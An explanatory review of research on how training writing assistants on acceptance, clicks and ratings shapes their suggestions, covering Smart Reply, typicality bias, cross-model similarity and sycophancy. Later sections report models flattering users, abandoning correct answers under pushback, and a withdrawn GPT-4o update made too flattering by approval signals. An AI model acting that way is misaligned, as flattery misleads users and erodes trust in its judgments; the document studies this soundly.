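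They recruited 74 people online to each write one review of the restaurant chain Chipotle, using a keyboard that showed three phrases at a time. A simple language model trained on Yelp restaurant reviews generated each phrase by drawing six words at random, with a temperature of 0.5 to favor likely words. Writers could accept the whole phrase or only its beginning. For each suggestion, the researchers logged the text so far, the phrase, the number of words the writer accepted and the probability with which the model had generated the phrase. The log covered 5,125 words of reviews and almost 30,000 suggestions.

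The logged probabilities let them estimate how a different model would have done without showing it to anyone. The method, called importance weighting, counts an acceptance more heavily if the new model would have made the suggestion more often than the original did:

$$\hat{R}^M(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \,\min\left\{M,\ \frac{h(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\right\}.$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the number of words the writer accepted from phrase $y_i$ after the text $x_i$. The original model suggested that phrase with probability $p_i$, and the new model $h$ would suggest it with probability $h(y_i \mid x_i)$. If these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.06, the new model would show the phrase three times as often, so each accepted word counts three times.

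The cap *M*, which Arnold and colleagues set at 10, limits the influence of flukes. Suppose the original model showed a phrase with probability 0.001 and the new one would show it with probability 0.05. If one writer accepted two words of the phrase, that would add 100 words to the sum without the cap and 20 with it. The cap makes the estimate cautious, but it also gives a new model little credit for phrases that the original almost never showed, so the log cannot be used to learn whether writers would have welcomed very unusual wording.

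The researchers first tried the method on a simulated writer who liked long words, meaning words of six or more letters. For a single suggestion, their formula for this writer's behavior amounts to

$$\frac{a}{1-a} = e^{D}\,\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where *p* is the probability that the writer would have produced the phrase anyway, *D* is its desirability and *a* is the chance that the writer accepts it. Applied to the four-word model, this gives "great" an appeal factor $e^D$ of about 2.1 when it wins 58 percent acceptance, and "superb" a factor of 11 when it wins 66 percent. To draw level with "great", "superb" would need to be about 3.8 times as appealing. In the simulation, the trained model learned to offer phrases that the writer wanted, and it earned a higher reward than the cautious estimate had predicted.

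For the human reviewers, the new model scored each possible next word by its probability under the Yelp model, its length and its part of speech. Training adjusted the weights of these features to maximize the estimated number of accepted words. When Arnold and colleagues tested it on parts of the log they had kept out of training, it had a higher estimated reward than the original model. It also beat a version that could adjust only the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favors likely words, so that adjustment alone was not enough to explain the gain.

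Arnold and colleagues concluded that the writers seemed to prefer long words and pronouns and to avoid punctuation. The new model's weight on a word's log probability was 2.04, almost exactly what the original temperature of 0.5 implies (1/0.5 = 2), so it favored likely words about as strongly as the old one. Long words received a bonus of 0.92, which makes a long word about 2.5 times as likely to appear as a short one with the same probability and part of speech. A short word offsets that bonus if it is about 1.6 times as probable. Pronouns, which are not vivid words, received a larger bonus (1.68) than adjectives (1.03).

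Training on acceptance therefore did not make these suggestions simply blander, and it did not turn them toward rare wording either. There are several reasons not to lean on the result too heavily. No writer ever used the trained model, so its gain is only an estimate from the log. The reward was the number of accepted words, which gives more credit for a long phrase than the acceptance rate does. The instructions asked for an "entertaining, colorful, interesting" review and promised a bonus for the best one, which may have encouraged people to choose longer words than they would in an ordinary message. Arnold and colleagues also assumed that all writers had the same preferences, and they did not measure whether the reviews resembled one another. (Arnold returned to the effect of suggestions on wording in a later experiment with photo captions.)

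### Clicks on generic replies

Google's ready-made email replies provide the most direct evidence that acceptance can reward generic wording. For *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, a Google team trained a model to pick out the true reply to an email from among replies to other emails. Common replies turned up especially often as wrong answers during this training, so the model learned to avoid them and tended to suggest long, specific ones. The team then added a bonus for common replies:

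$$\text{score} = S_m(x, y) + \alpha \log P_{LM}(y).$$

$S_m$ measures how well reply *y* fits email *x*, $P_{LM}$ is how probable the reply is in general, and α sets the size of the bonus for more probable replies. Suppose a specific reply has a fit score of 5 and a general probability of one in a million, while a generic reply has a fit score of 4 and a probability of one in a thousand. With α = 0.1, the specific reply scores 3.6 in total and the generic one 3.3. Raising α to 0.2 gives the generic reply the higher total, 2.6 against 2.2.

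The team tuned α in experiments on real users, measuring the conversion rate, the percentage of times that users clicked one of the suggestions when they appeared. The new system's rate was 67 percent of the older system's without the bonus and 88 percent with it, an increase of nearly a third. The team attributed this to users being more likely to find short, generic replies appropriate.

One of its examples complicates this explanation. For the question "Did you manage to print the document?", the system without the bonus suggested "It's printed", "I have printed it" and "Yes, all done". With the bonus, it suggested "Yes, I did", "Yes, it's done" and "No, I didn't". The second set is more generic, but it is the only one that helps someone who has not printed the document, so part of the gain may come from covering more answers.

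The older system had the opposite problem, because its raw output favored common, unspecific replies. Kannan and colleagues had to penalize replies that would suit a broad range of emails. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the penalty pushed "Yes!" out of the top ten. They added it because people in their user studies found suggestions most useful when they were highly specific to the message, but they give no click figures for the penalty alone. Since one Google team had to make its suggestions more generic and the other less, a reply apparently does best if it is general enough to be true for many people and specific enough to answer the email.

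An experiment in *Who Wrote this?* suggests that people are less likely to accept a reply that is too general. In 2022, 346 employees of two German companies answered twelve work emails. Some saw suggestions from an existing AI reply system. Others saw suggestions based on the three most common answers that five employees had written to each email. Participants accepted a suggestion 92.1 percent of the time when it was based on the employees' answers and 87.4 percent of the time when it came from the AI. The gap was widest for an email that asked people to confirm when they would arrive, with rates of 88.9 and 66.6 percent. The AI's replies to that email were general, and many people who saw them preferred to type a time.

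Another group had only a few seconds to answer each email, and its acceptance rate for the same AI suggestions was lower, at 83.0 percent. For an email that asked two questions, the rate dropped from 69.6 to 54.0 percent. For a simple note of thanks, everyone in the hurried group accepted a suggestion, most often "You're welcome!" Judged by acceptance, generic replies did better on routine messages than on those where the sender needed particular information.

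### Why suggested replies are so agreeable

Kannan and colleagues noticed that their model strongly favored positive replies, while refusals such as "I can't make it" typically scored low. They thought positive replies might be more common in email, and that people who refuse may prefer less direct wording, which would put refusals at a disadvantage in any system that ranks individual phrases. Suppose 60 percent of people accept an invitation, and half of them write "Sure, I'll be there". That reply has a probability of 0.30. If the other 40 percent decline in twenty equally common ways, each refusal has a probability of only 0.02, so none will be suggested.

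Google added a rule to deal with this. If at least one of the top two suggestions is clearly affirmative and none of the top three is negative, the system runs a second search among negative replies only and puts the best one in third place. A matching rule adds a positive reply when all the candidates are negative. For the meeting invitation, the final suggestions were "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". Across all messages, 20 percent of the suggestions people used came from third place, which usually held the reply added for variety.

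The system learned this positive lean by imitating people's emails, before anyone trained it on clicks. How often a phrase appears in old emails is also a poor guide to whether people will accept it. *Who Wrote this?* quotes an account that early versions of Smart Reply most often suggested "I love you", whether the user was writing to a boss or a sibling.

In the German experiment, 86 percent of the AI's suggestions were positive, compared with 78 percent of the human-written ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, their tone averaged 0.55 and 0.36. The replies people sent differed in the same direction, averaging 0.58 with the AI's suggestions and 0.47 with the human-written ones. People accepted most suggestions, so much of this difference comes from the suggestions themselves. They accepted the human-written suggestions more often, so there is no sign here that acceptance rewards extra cheerfulness,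 although the two sets also differed in quality.

Seeing positive suggestions may have little influence on what people write for themselves. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports that Mieczkowski and colleagues found suggested replies to be significantly more positive than people's own language, but that this bias did not carry over to the messages people composed after seeing them.

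### How a varied menu can make replies more alike

Google's system also removes suggestions that repeat the meaning of a higher-ranked one. When Kannan and colleagues turned off both this step and the rule about refusals, and showed the three highest-scoring replies, clicks fell by about 7.5 percent in relative terms. Acceptance therefore rewards some variety within a menu, but only modestly.

Microsoft found something similar in its messaging service Skype. *Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (Deb, Bailey and Shokouhi, 2019) describes a system meant to answer "Want to meet up for lunch?" with suggestions like "Sure", "Sorry I can't" and "What time?" instead of "Sure", "No problem!" and "Ok". For each message, the system makes 300 random guesses at a reply. Each guess counts as a vote for the closest candidate reply, and the candidates with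 the most votes appear in the menu. On test messages, raters found suggestions with the same meaning in 19.9 percent of the new menus, down from 31.7 percent. The rate of unsuitable suggestions hardly changed, at 8.0 and 7.8 percent.

Deb and colleagues then gave the new system to 10 percent of Skype users for two weeks. The click rate was 4.7 percent higher than with the old system, again in relative terms. Clicks on the second suggestion rose by 10.3 percent and on the third by 6.7 percent, but clicks on the first did not change significantly. Microsoft switched all Skype users to the new system. The researchers also tried it on email replies in Outlook and saw "similar gains", but did not publish the figures.

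Towle and Zhou (2023), in *Model-Based Simulation for Optimising Smart Reply*, aim to maximize the chance that at least one reply in a menu of suggestions conveys what the user wants to say. Their system simulates likely replies and scores the whole menu by how close its best option comes to each one. If the menu already has a way to say yes, adding a way to say no raises the score much more than adding another yes, so the options that one user sees become varied without a separate rule.

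A menu of suggested replies that is better by this standard can make different people's replies more alike. Suppose that, when a friend asks "How are you?", 50 percent of people would write "I'm good", 30 percent "I'm doing well" and 20 percent "Not great". The chance that two replies match word for word is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38 percent. A menu with "I'm good" and "I'm doing well" offers 80 percent of people the reply they would have written anyway. If the other 20 percent still type "Not great", the replies stay the same and most people save some typing.

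A designer then notices that both options mean the same thing and replaces "I'm doing well" with "Not great". If the people who would have written "I'm doing well" now tap "I'm good", acceptance rises from 80 to 100 percent. But 80 percent of people now send "I'm good", and the chance of a match rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 percent. The menu covers more meanings because it offers only one wording for each.

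Real systems have the same structure. Google keeps only the highest-scoring reply for each meaning, so people who want to give the same answer to the same email see the same words. Google also built its fixed list of replies from the most frequent sentences in people's emails and left out some that people write, such as "yup, got it thx", because they were too informal to match the rest of the product. Microsoft used a language model's scores to choose about 30,000 of the 100,000 most frequent replies on Skype.

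Kannan and colleagues report that in a sample of 10 million short replies people had written, more than 40 percent occurred only once. They also report that Smart Reply processed hundreds of millions of messages a day and offered suggestions for about 11 percent of them, yet generated only about 12,900 different suggestions daily, of which people used 4,115. These figures do not prove that Smart Reply made email more uniform, because people who tapped "Thanks!" might have typed it anyway, and nobody compared their replies with what they would have written without the suggestions.

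### The missing comparison

To test whether optimizing for acceptance makes texts blander or more alike, researchers could train two otherwise identical assistants, one on acceptance and one on another target, give them to similar groups of writers and compare the resulting texts. No published study appears to have done this for prose.

The closest evidence on this question comes from an experiment at Meta. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a tool that suggests variations on an advertiser's own text. Both versions started from the same language model and learned to imitate a curated set of ads. One was then trained further to produce text that Facebook users would click on. The researchers based its reward on past cases in which an advertiser had tried different texts with the same image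 and audience, which showed them which text drew more clicks. They also penalized length, because the model otherwise wrote ads that were too long.

Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned the two versions to 34,849 American advertisers for ten weeks in early 2024. Readers clicked on roughly 3.3 percent of the ads they saw from advertisers with the click-trained version, compared with 3.1 percent for the other version, a relative increase of 6.7 percent. Advertisers with the click-trained version also created more variations, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, although they did not create more ads. Jiang and colleagues took this as a sign that advertisers were more willing to use the suggestions. If so, training the model on what readers click also made writers more likely to accept its suggestions.

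However, the reward in this experiment was based on readers' clicks, not on whether advertisers would choose a text. Jiang and colleagues did not report whether the ads became more alike, and they listed creativity and the diversity of ads on the platform as topics for future work. The experiment produced about 640,000 ad variations from two randomly assigned groups, so Meta could presumably use data it already has to compare how alike the ads were in each group.

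Other studies have only some of what is needed to test whether acceptance rewards bland suggestions. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) trains identical models on acceptance signals and on human preference labels, but the acceptance comes from a community responding to posts, not a writer responding to a suggestion. Chitnis and colleagues trained completions to increase typing speed, but their simulated user had a fixed sentence to type, so no suggestion could change the text. In *MindCopilot*, Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose measuring writing assistants by acceptance and editing effort, and note that a system could learn from acceptance.

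Fang and colleagues also show how hard it would be to replace the writers in such a study with a language model. They had models judge whether a writer should accept a suggestion by checking a series of criteria, from basic correctness to whether it matched the writer's style and meaning. The best combination agreed with human experts 82 percent of the time. But most of that agreement could have been chance, because Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.25.

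*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) also varied the writers' goals but kept the assistant the same. Participants rewarded for originality produced more diverse texts than those rewarded for technical quality, and they adopted less of the AI's wording. Their texts were still less diverse than those of people writing without AI. Participants with more experience of AI relied more on its suggestions and produced more similar texts. The four-word model predicts this similarity when many people accept the same suggestions, but the rewards may also have changed how people edited the wording they kept. Much of the added variety seems to have come from those edits, which an acceptance rate does not measure.

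## What ratings and approval reward: typical text and flattery

Developers get the ratings for preference training from paid raters and from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The claim that approval rewards typical text and sycophancy is about these ratings, so evidence about when writers press Tab to accept a suggestion can't settle it.

### How a rating differs from an acceptance

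A writer who accepts a suggestion puts those words into their own document, usually under their own name. Someone who rates an answer judges all of it at once, often after they have finished with it, and may never use it. Suppose an assistant drafts a four-paragraph complaint to a landlord, and the third paragraph makes a threat the tenant would never make. In an editor, the tenant can accept the other three paragraphs and leave that one out, whereas a thumbs-up would reward the whole draft, including the threat.

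Optimizing for acceptance gives a maker a reason to learn each writer's habits, because some accepted suggestions are words the writer was about to type anyway. Paid ratings don't give the maker this reason, because a rater judging a stranger's letter to a landlord has no words of their own in mind. But a rater can notice that the whole letter is badly organized or gets a fact wrong, which the maker could not learn from a log of accepted phrases.

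A rating can reward how a response made the user feel, even if the user took no text from it. Someone who shows an assistant a short story and is told that the ending is moving may click thumbs-up. The developer would then have a positive rating for praise, although an acceptance log would record nothing.

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues, a team from Berkeley and eBay, documented how 32 AI products ask users for feedback. They warn that a vote for or against an answer does not show which aspect of it the person liked. They also cite a survey by Kirk and colleagues of 1,500 people from 75 countries, in which average scores hid the preferences of minority groups.

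### How training magnifies a small preference

Developers commonly turn ratings into a numerical reward with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

In the earlier example, where 60 out of 100 raters prefer the plainer of two cover-letter openings, its reward is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than the other's. Preference training seeks the highest average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the original model, and the best possible solution has a simple form:

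$$p_1(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $p_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of writing answer *y*, $p_1(y)$ is the probability after training, $r(y)$ is the answer's reward, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the original model was equally likely to write either opening, the trained model's odds of writing the plainer one are $(60/40)^{1/\beta}$. The table shows how often the trained model would write the plainer opening.

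| Raters who prefer the plainer opening | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With a weak penalty, a slight preference among raters becomes a strong tendency in the model. The 40 percent of raters who liked the other opening would almost never see it. These figures describe the end point of ideal training, which real training only approaches.

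### Raters' preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a bias of this kind toward familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They draw on findings in psychology that people like things more after seeing them repeatedly, and tend to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. Their formula for the reward separates an answer's real usefulness, *u*, from its familiarity:

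$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log p_0(y) + \epsilon.$$

The middle term uses the answer's probability under the original model as a stand-in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. The last term is noise that is the same for every answer to a request, so it has no effect on which answer wins. Putting this reward into the solution above gives

$$p_1(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{u(y)/\beta}.$$

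The exponent γ equals 1 + α/β, so any bias toward familiar text makes it larger than 1. When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training just raises each probability to the power γ and rescales, which is what lowering the temperature does. Suppose three equally good openings have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance that two applicants get the same one is 38 percent. If α equals β, then γ is 2, the probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the chance of a match rises to 50 percent. If α is three times β, the first opening has a probability of 0.87 and the chance of a match is 76 percent. Raters can cause this without disliking the rare openings, simply by leaning toward the common one when they have no other reason to choose.

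To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, where each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating, and calculated each answer's probability under two models that had not gone through preference training. Raters found the more probable answers more helpful. The estimate of α, which would be zero if there were no bias, was 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

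Zhang and colleagues fitted the 0.57 to the log probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), but the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't go straight into the exponent. If two equally useful 200-token answers differ by 0.1 in average log probability, a bias that follows the average gives the more familiar one a bonus of 0.057, which at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds against the other by about 1.8. If the bias followed the total, the bonus would be 11.4 and the other answer would practically disappear. Only the first calculation matches what they measured, so the data support a noticeable tilt toward familiar answers more clearly than a collapse onto one of them.

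Equally correct answers can also differ in usefulness. An answer can be improbable because it is original or because it is clumsy. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier research in which raising the temperature made text more incoherent but only slightly more novel, and quality fell when text was either very probable or very improbable. Some of the apparent preference for familiar text may therefore be a reasonable dislike of bad prose.

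Replacing human raters with models would not solve the problem. The same paper describes work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that model judges prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that training after the initial stage makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge. The preference for predictable text presumably comes mostly from the initial stage, when the model learns to predict what people write.

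According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that training a model to imitate example answers preserved diversity, while preference training reduced it. After preference training, the answers all had the same meaning for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in one test set. But that test set, TruthfulQA, consists of factual questions, and it isn't a problem for answers to agree on a fact.

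Models can also produce similar text by imitating their training data. The same paper reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring tale of a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data it learned from after its initial training. Narrowing is not inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models give more varied answers than the data they are supposed to match. Ratings are one of several causes of narrow output, and their share probably varies by model.

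A model that gives narrow answers to an ordinary request may still be able to produce more varied ones. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, they kept getting California and Texas. When they asked for several states with a probability for each, Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

### Do different models give the same answers?

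*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025; a different Jiang led the Facebook experiment) found too little variety across models for people to keep their writing distinct by using different assistants. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (University of Washington Allen School, 2026).

The team collected 26,070 real open-ended requests to a chatbot and chose 100 for its main tests. Each of 25 models answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow considerable randomness. For every model and request, the team calculated the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the 50 answers. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. When the temperature was raised to 2, with a method intended to keep the text coherent, 61 percent of pairs were still above 0.8.

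For each pair of different models, the average similarity between their answers was between 0.71 and 0.82. Some of the overlap was word for word. Asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

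Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of this open. They suggest that the models may share training data or have learned from one another's output, and they do not attribute it to ratings. They studied ratings in a separate test, in which 25 people judged each of 750 answers and each of 500 pairs of answers. People often disagreed about which of two answers was better. The scores of reward models, which developers train to predict human ratings, tracked the average human rating less closely when the answers were of similar quality.

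Jiang and colleagues infer that a reward model may score two answers differently when people like them equally, and so teach a chat model to favor one of them. Under the formula for preference training, if two answers start out equally likely and the reward model scores one 0.2 higher for no good reason, a model trained with β = 0.1 would produce that answer 88 percent of the time. But the drop in correlation is weak evidence that reward models are unusually bad at judging answers that people like equally. Correlations nearly always fall when researchers restrict the data to a narrow range, because less real variation is left to predict.

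### How much of the sameness comes from the question

Two answers to the same question will resemble each other even if they express different ideas. This is the main objection in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026). The original paper compared its figures with the similarity of randomly paired answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Half of these pairs had similarities above about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent exceeded 0.8.

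A good part of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. This doesn't explain all of it, because the original paper's same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither team compared the models with people who answered the same requests, so nobody knows how much more alike the models' answers are than people's would be. An October 2026 revision of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

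Schaeffer and colleagues also reexamined the best-known example from Jiang and colleagues' paper, in which models were asked for a metaphor about time. The original answers appeared to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 more recent models and had a language model label each comparison. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent. Many rarer images also appeared, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried.

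The answers look no more diverse after this correction. Many of the rare images came from answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that used only one, 85.1 percent used the river, so two picked at random would both use it 72 percent of the time. If the answers were split evenly between two metaphors, two would match 50 percent of the time. In the answers that the original authors supplied, the river's share was 90.2 percent.

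Another problem is that embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a pair of answers with an embedding similarity of 0.85 that people rated only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. They had people rate 90 pairs for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the meaning ratings and no significant correlation with the form ratings. Matching the answers sentence by sentence had a higher correlation with the meaning ratings, at 0.61.

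They then compared 18 models using 25 measures, from shared phrases to the way answers open and close. For each measure, they calculated the average distance *D* between two answers from the same model, from different models and from random pairs, and combined them:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{different}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{same}}}.$$

An *N* of 1 means two models differ from each other no more than one model differs from itself. For embeddings, the three distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, so *N* was 0.719/0.794, or 0.91. For the type of opening, *N* was only 0.12, so models begin answers in recognizably different ways. Qiu and colleagues summarize this by saying that models say similar things in different words.

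In five families of models with a release each year from 2024 to 2026, each model's answers became more alike on most of the measures that changed. Answers from different models moved further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed, although their embeddings moved closer together. So colleagues who all use one assistant now get more similar suggestions than in 2024, while people who use different assistants may get more variety in wording, though perhaps not in ideas.

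Qiu and colleagues also compared two publicly documented models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. During preference training, the average embedding distance between the two models' answers fell by about a third, from 0.252 to 0.172, and their wording overlapped more. By the end of training, however, the models differed more in how they used headings and how they opened and closed answers. The same institute made both models, so they may have converged partly because they learned from similar preference data.

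### Praise and the thumbs-up button

In a survey by Coelho and Hale, cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), people listing what they want from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. But *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people's preferences could favor answers that agreed with the user, even when those answers were no more truthful. It also found that models gave warmer feedback on work when the user claimed to have written it, and abandoned correct answers when the user challenged them.

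The best-known case in a commercial product came in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model too flattering. Frik and colleagues report that OpenAI named an additional reward signal, based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as one contributing factor. The company did not blame the clicks alone, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from them.

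An invented example shows how adding such a signal could tip a model from candor to flattery. Suppose an assistant can either criticize or praise a weak draft, and is equally likely to do either before training. The main reward is 0.2 higher for criticism, and the reward based on clicks is 0.5 higher for praise. With β = 0.1 and no weight on clicks, the trained model criticizes the draft 88 percent of the time. If the developer adds the click reward at 0.3 times its full strength, the combined reward is only 0.05 higher for criticism, and the model criticizes 62 percent of the time. At half strength, the combined reward is 0.05 higher for praise, and the model criticizes 38 percent of the time, even though the main reward hasn't changed.

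Naveed and Fain summarize several experiments on conversations, which suggest that agreeable assistants can affect people's judgment as well as please them. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice about personal conflicts made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme. In other studies, more agreement did not always produce more trust, and the effect depended on the task and on how the assistant expressed agreement.

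### An experiment with four personalities

Naveed and Fain tested whether making an assistant more sycophantic increases people's approval of it and makes it less helpful to them. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. The accuracy-first version was told to judge claims on their merits, correct errors directly and change its position only if the user offered a real reason. A gently sycophantic version was told to begin with agreement and raise concerns tentatively. An openly sycophantic version was told never to say users were wrong and to back down if they objected. The default version received no special instructions about its manner.

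The researchers first gave the four versions standard tests. All four scored between 53 and 54 percent on neutral knowledge questions, but they differed greatly when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. On one set of questions, where 50 percent agreement would be neutral, the default version agreed with the user's stated view 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for the accuracy-first version and 89.5 percent for the openly sycophantic one.

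In one test, the assistant commented on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user such as "I really like" or "I wrote". When the user claimed to like the work, the default version, which had no instructions to flatter, gave more positive comments in 94.7 percent of the comparisons that were not ties. This was slightly more often than either sycophantic version. The accuracy-first version's comments became more positive in 65.2 percent.

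In the first experiment with people, 200 Americans each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one version of the assistant. After each conversation they rated it on five-point scales. In the second, another 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbors. They wrote a first draft alone, asked the assistant for feedback at least twice and revised the draft themselves. The assistant was allowed to comment and offer short example phrases, but not to rewrite the email. Another language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5, without information about which assistant each writer had used.

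| | Accuracy-first | Default | Gently sycophantic | Openly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Feedback warmer after "I wrote" | 64.4% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| Respect, compared with accuracy-first | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction, compared with accuracy-first | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Discussions after which confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
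| Average gain in email score | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Words added to the email | 14.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 |

People who discussed policy with the accuracy-first version felt less respected and less satisfied than everyone else, and trusted it less than people trusted the default. The two sycophantic versions were not rated significantly higher than the default. Naveed and Fain suggest that the default may already have been so agreeable that more agreement made no difference.

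The low ratings may have reflected the assistant's manner as much as its disagreement. The accuracy-first version was instructed to "Skip unnecessary praise and filler" and to stop once it had made its point, while both sycophantic versions were instructed to be warm. A warm assistant that disagreed just as often might have been rated higher. The policy questions also had no right answers, and accuracy was tested separately, so participants were not knowingly preferring wrong answers.

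The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and the final scores did not differ detectably between the four versions. After adjusting for the first drafts, Naveed and Fain estimated that the accuracy-first version changed the final score by 0.03 points relative to the default, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.18. The upper end is more than half of the average improvement, so candor may still have affected the writing. Most participants rated their English as advanced and the emails were simple, so many may have had little room to improve.

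### What approval would do to a draft

A maker who chose among these four versions by average satisfaction would reject the accuracy-first one and would have no clear reason to choose an openly sycophantic version over the default. This is somewhat reassuring, but each participant saw only one version, and two experiments with about 200 people each can't detect small differences. Raters who see two answers side by side may notice a slight difference in warmth, and a company with millions of votes can measure a gap far too small for Naveed and Fain to find. Preference training could then enlarge that gap, as it enlarges a 52 to 48 split among raters. The GPT-4o update suggests that a maker can go past what users will tolerate before it notices.

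Typicality and flattery are likely to have different effects on how similar people's texts become. If a hundred people ask an assistant to rewrite their letters, a preference for familiar text pulls the letters toward the same phrases. If they ask for comments and the assistant tells each of them that the letter is excellent, the letters keep their differences and their faults. The email experiment gives a hint of this. Writers with the accuracy-first assistant added about eight more words than those with the gently sycophantic one, a statistically significant difference. They also changed more of their text overall, but that difference could be due to chance.

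A sycophantic assistant could still make letters more alike if users thank it for polite phrases that would please anyone, or if its praise makes them more willing to accept whatever wording it offers next. Naveed and Fain's experiments can't test either possibility. They report ratings for the policy discussions but not for the emails, so it is unclear whether people also resented candid comments on their writing. The assistant offered no finished sentences, so there was no acceptance rate to compare with the ratings. Naveed and Fain also graded each email separately and did not measure how similar different people's emails were.

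The 396 pairs of first and final drafts would allow that measurement because everyone wrote about the same two problems. Testing whether praise affects acceptance would take a new experiment. An assistant would offer every writer the same sentence, but first praise the drafts of only half of them. If the praised writers kept the sentence more often, the assistant's maker could raise acceptance without improving the suggestion.

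## How a suggestion changes what one person writes

An accepted suggestion changes a text only if the writer would otherwise have written something else. Researchers can't see that other text, so they compare what people write with and without suggestions, or with suggestions that have different slants. The experiments below test whether suggestions change writing at all. None of them compared an assistant optimized for acceptance with one that was not.

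A suggestion can change a text in several ways. In substitution, someone about to type "hitter" may see "man" and accept it instead. In skipping, someone about to write "on a green tennis court" may see "tennis" before typing "green", accept it, and leave out the color. A writer may also adopt an idea from a suggestion, with or without its wording, or ask for a rewrite and not notice that it makes a different point.

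### Photo captions with fewer unexpected words

*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) studied substitution and skipping with single-word suggestions. In the experiment, 109 people each described 12 photos on their own phones, which gave 1,308 captions. The instructions asked for specific and accurate captions and promised a small bonus for the best. Everyone wrote four captions with a keyboard that always showed three suggested words, four with one that hid all three when the probability of the most likely word fell below a threshold, and four with no suggestions. The researchers set the threshold so that suggestions would appear about half the time.

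The researchers called a word predictable if the system would have included it in its three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. For example, if the system's top three guesses after "a man holding a" are "surfboard", "tennis" and "baseball", and the writer's next word is "surfboard", that word counts as predictable even if the writer saw no suggestions. This let the researchers compare all the captions by the same standard.

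| | No suggestions | Always shown | Shown only when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per caption | 14.62 | 13.86 | 13.36 |
| Predictable words per caption | 7.93 | 8.31 | 7.53 |
| Unpredictable words per caption | 6.69 | 5.55 | 5.83 |
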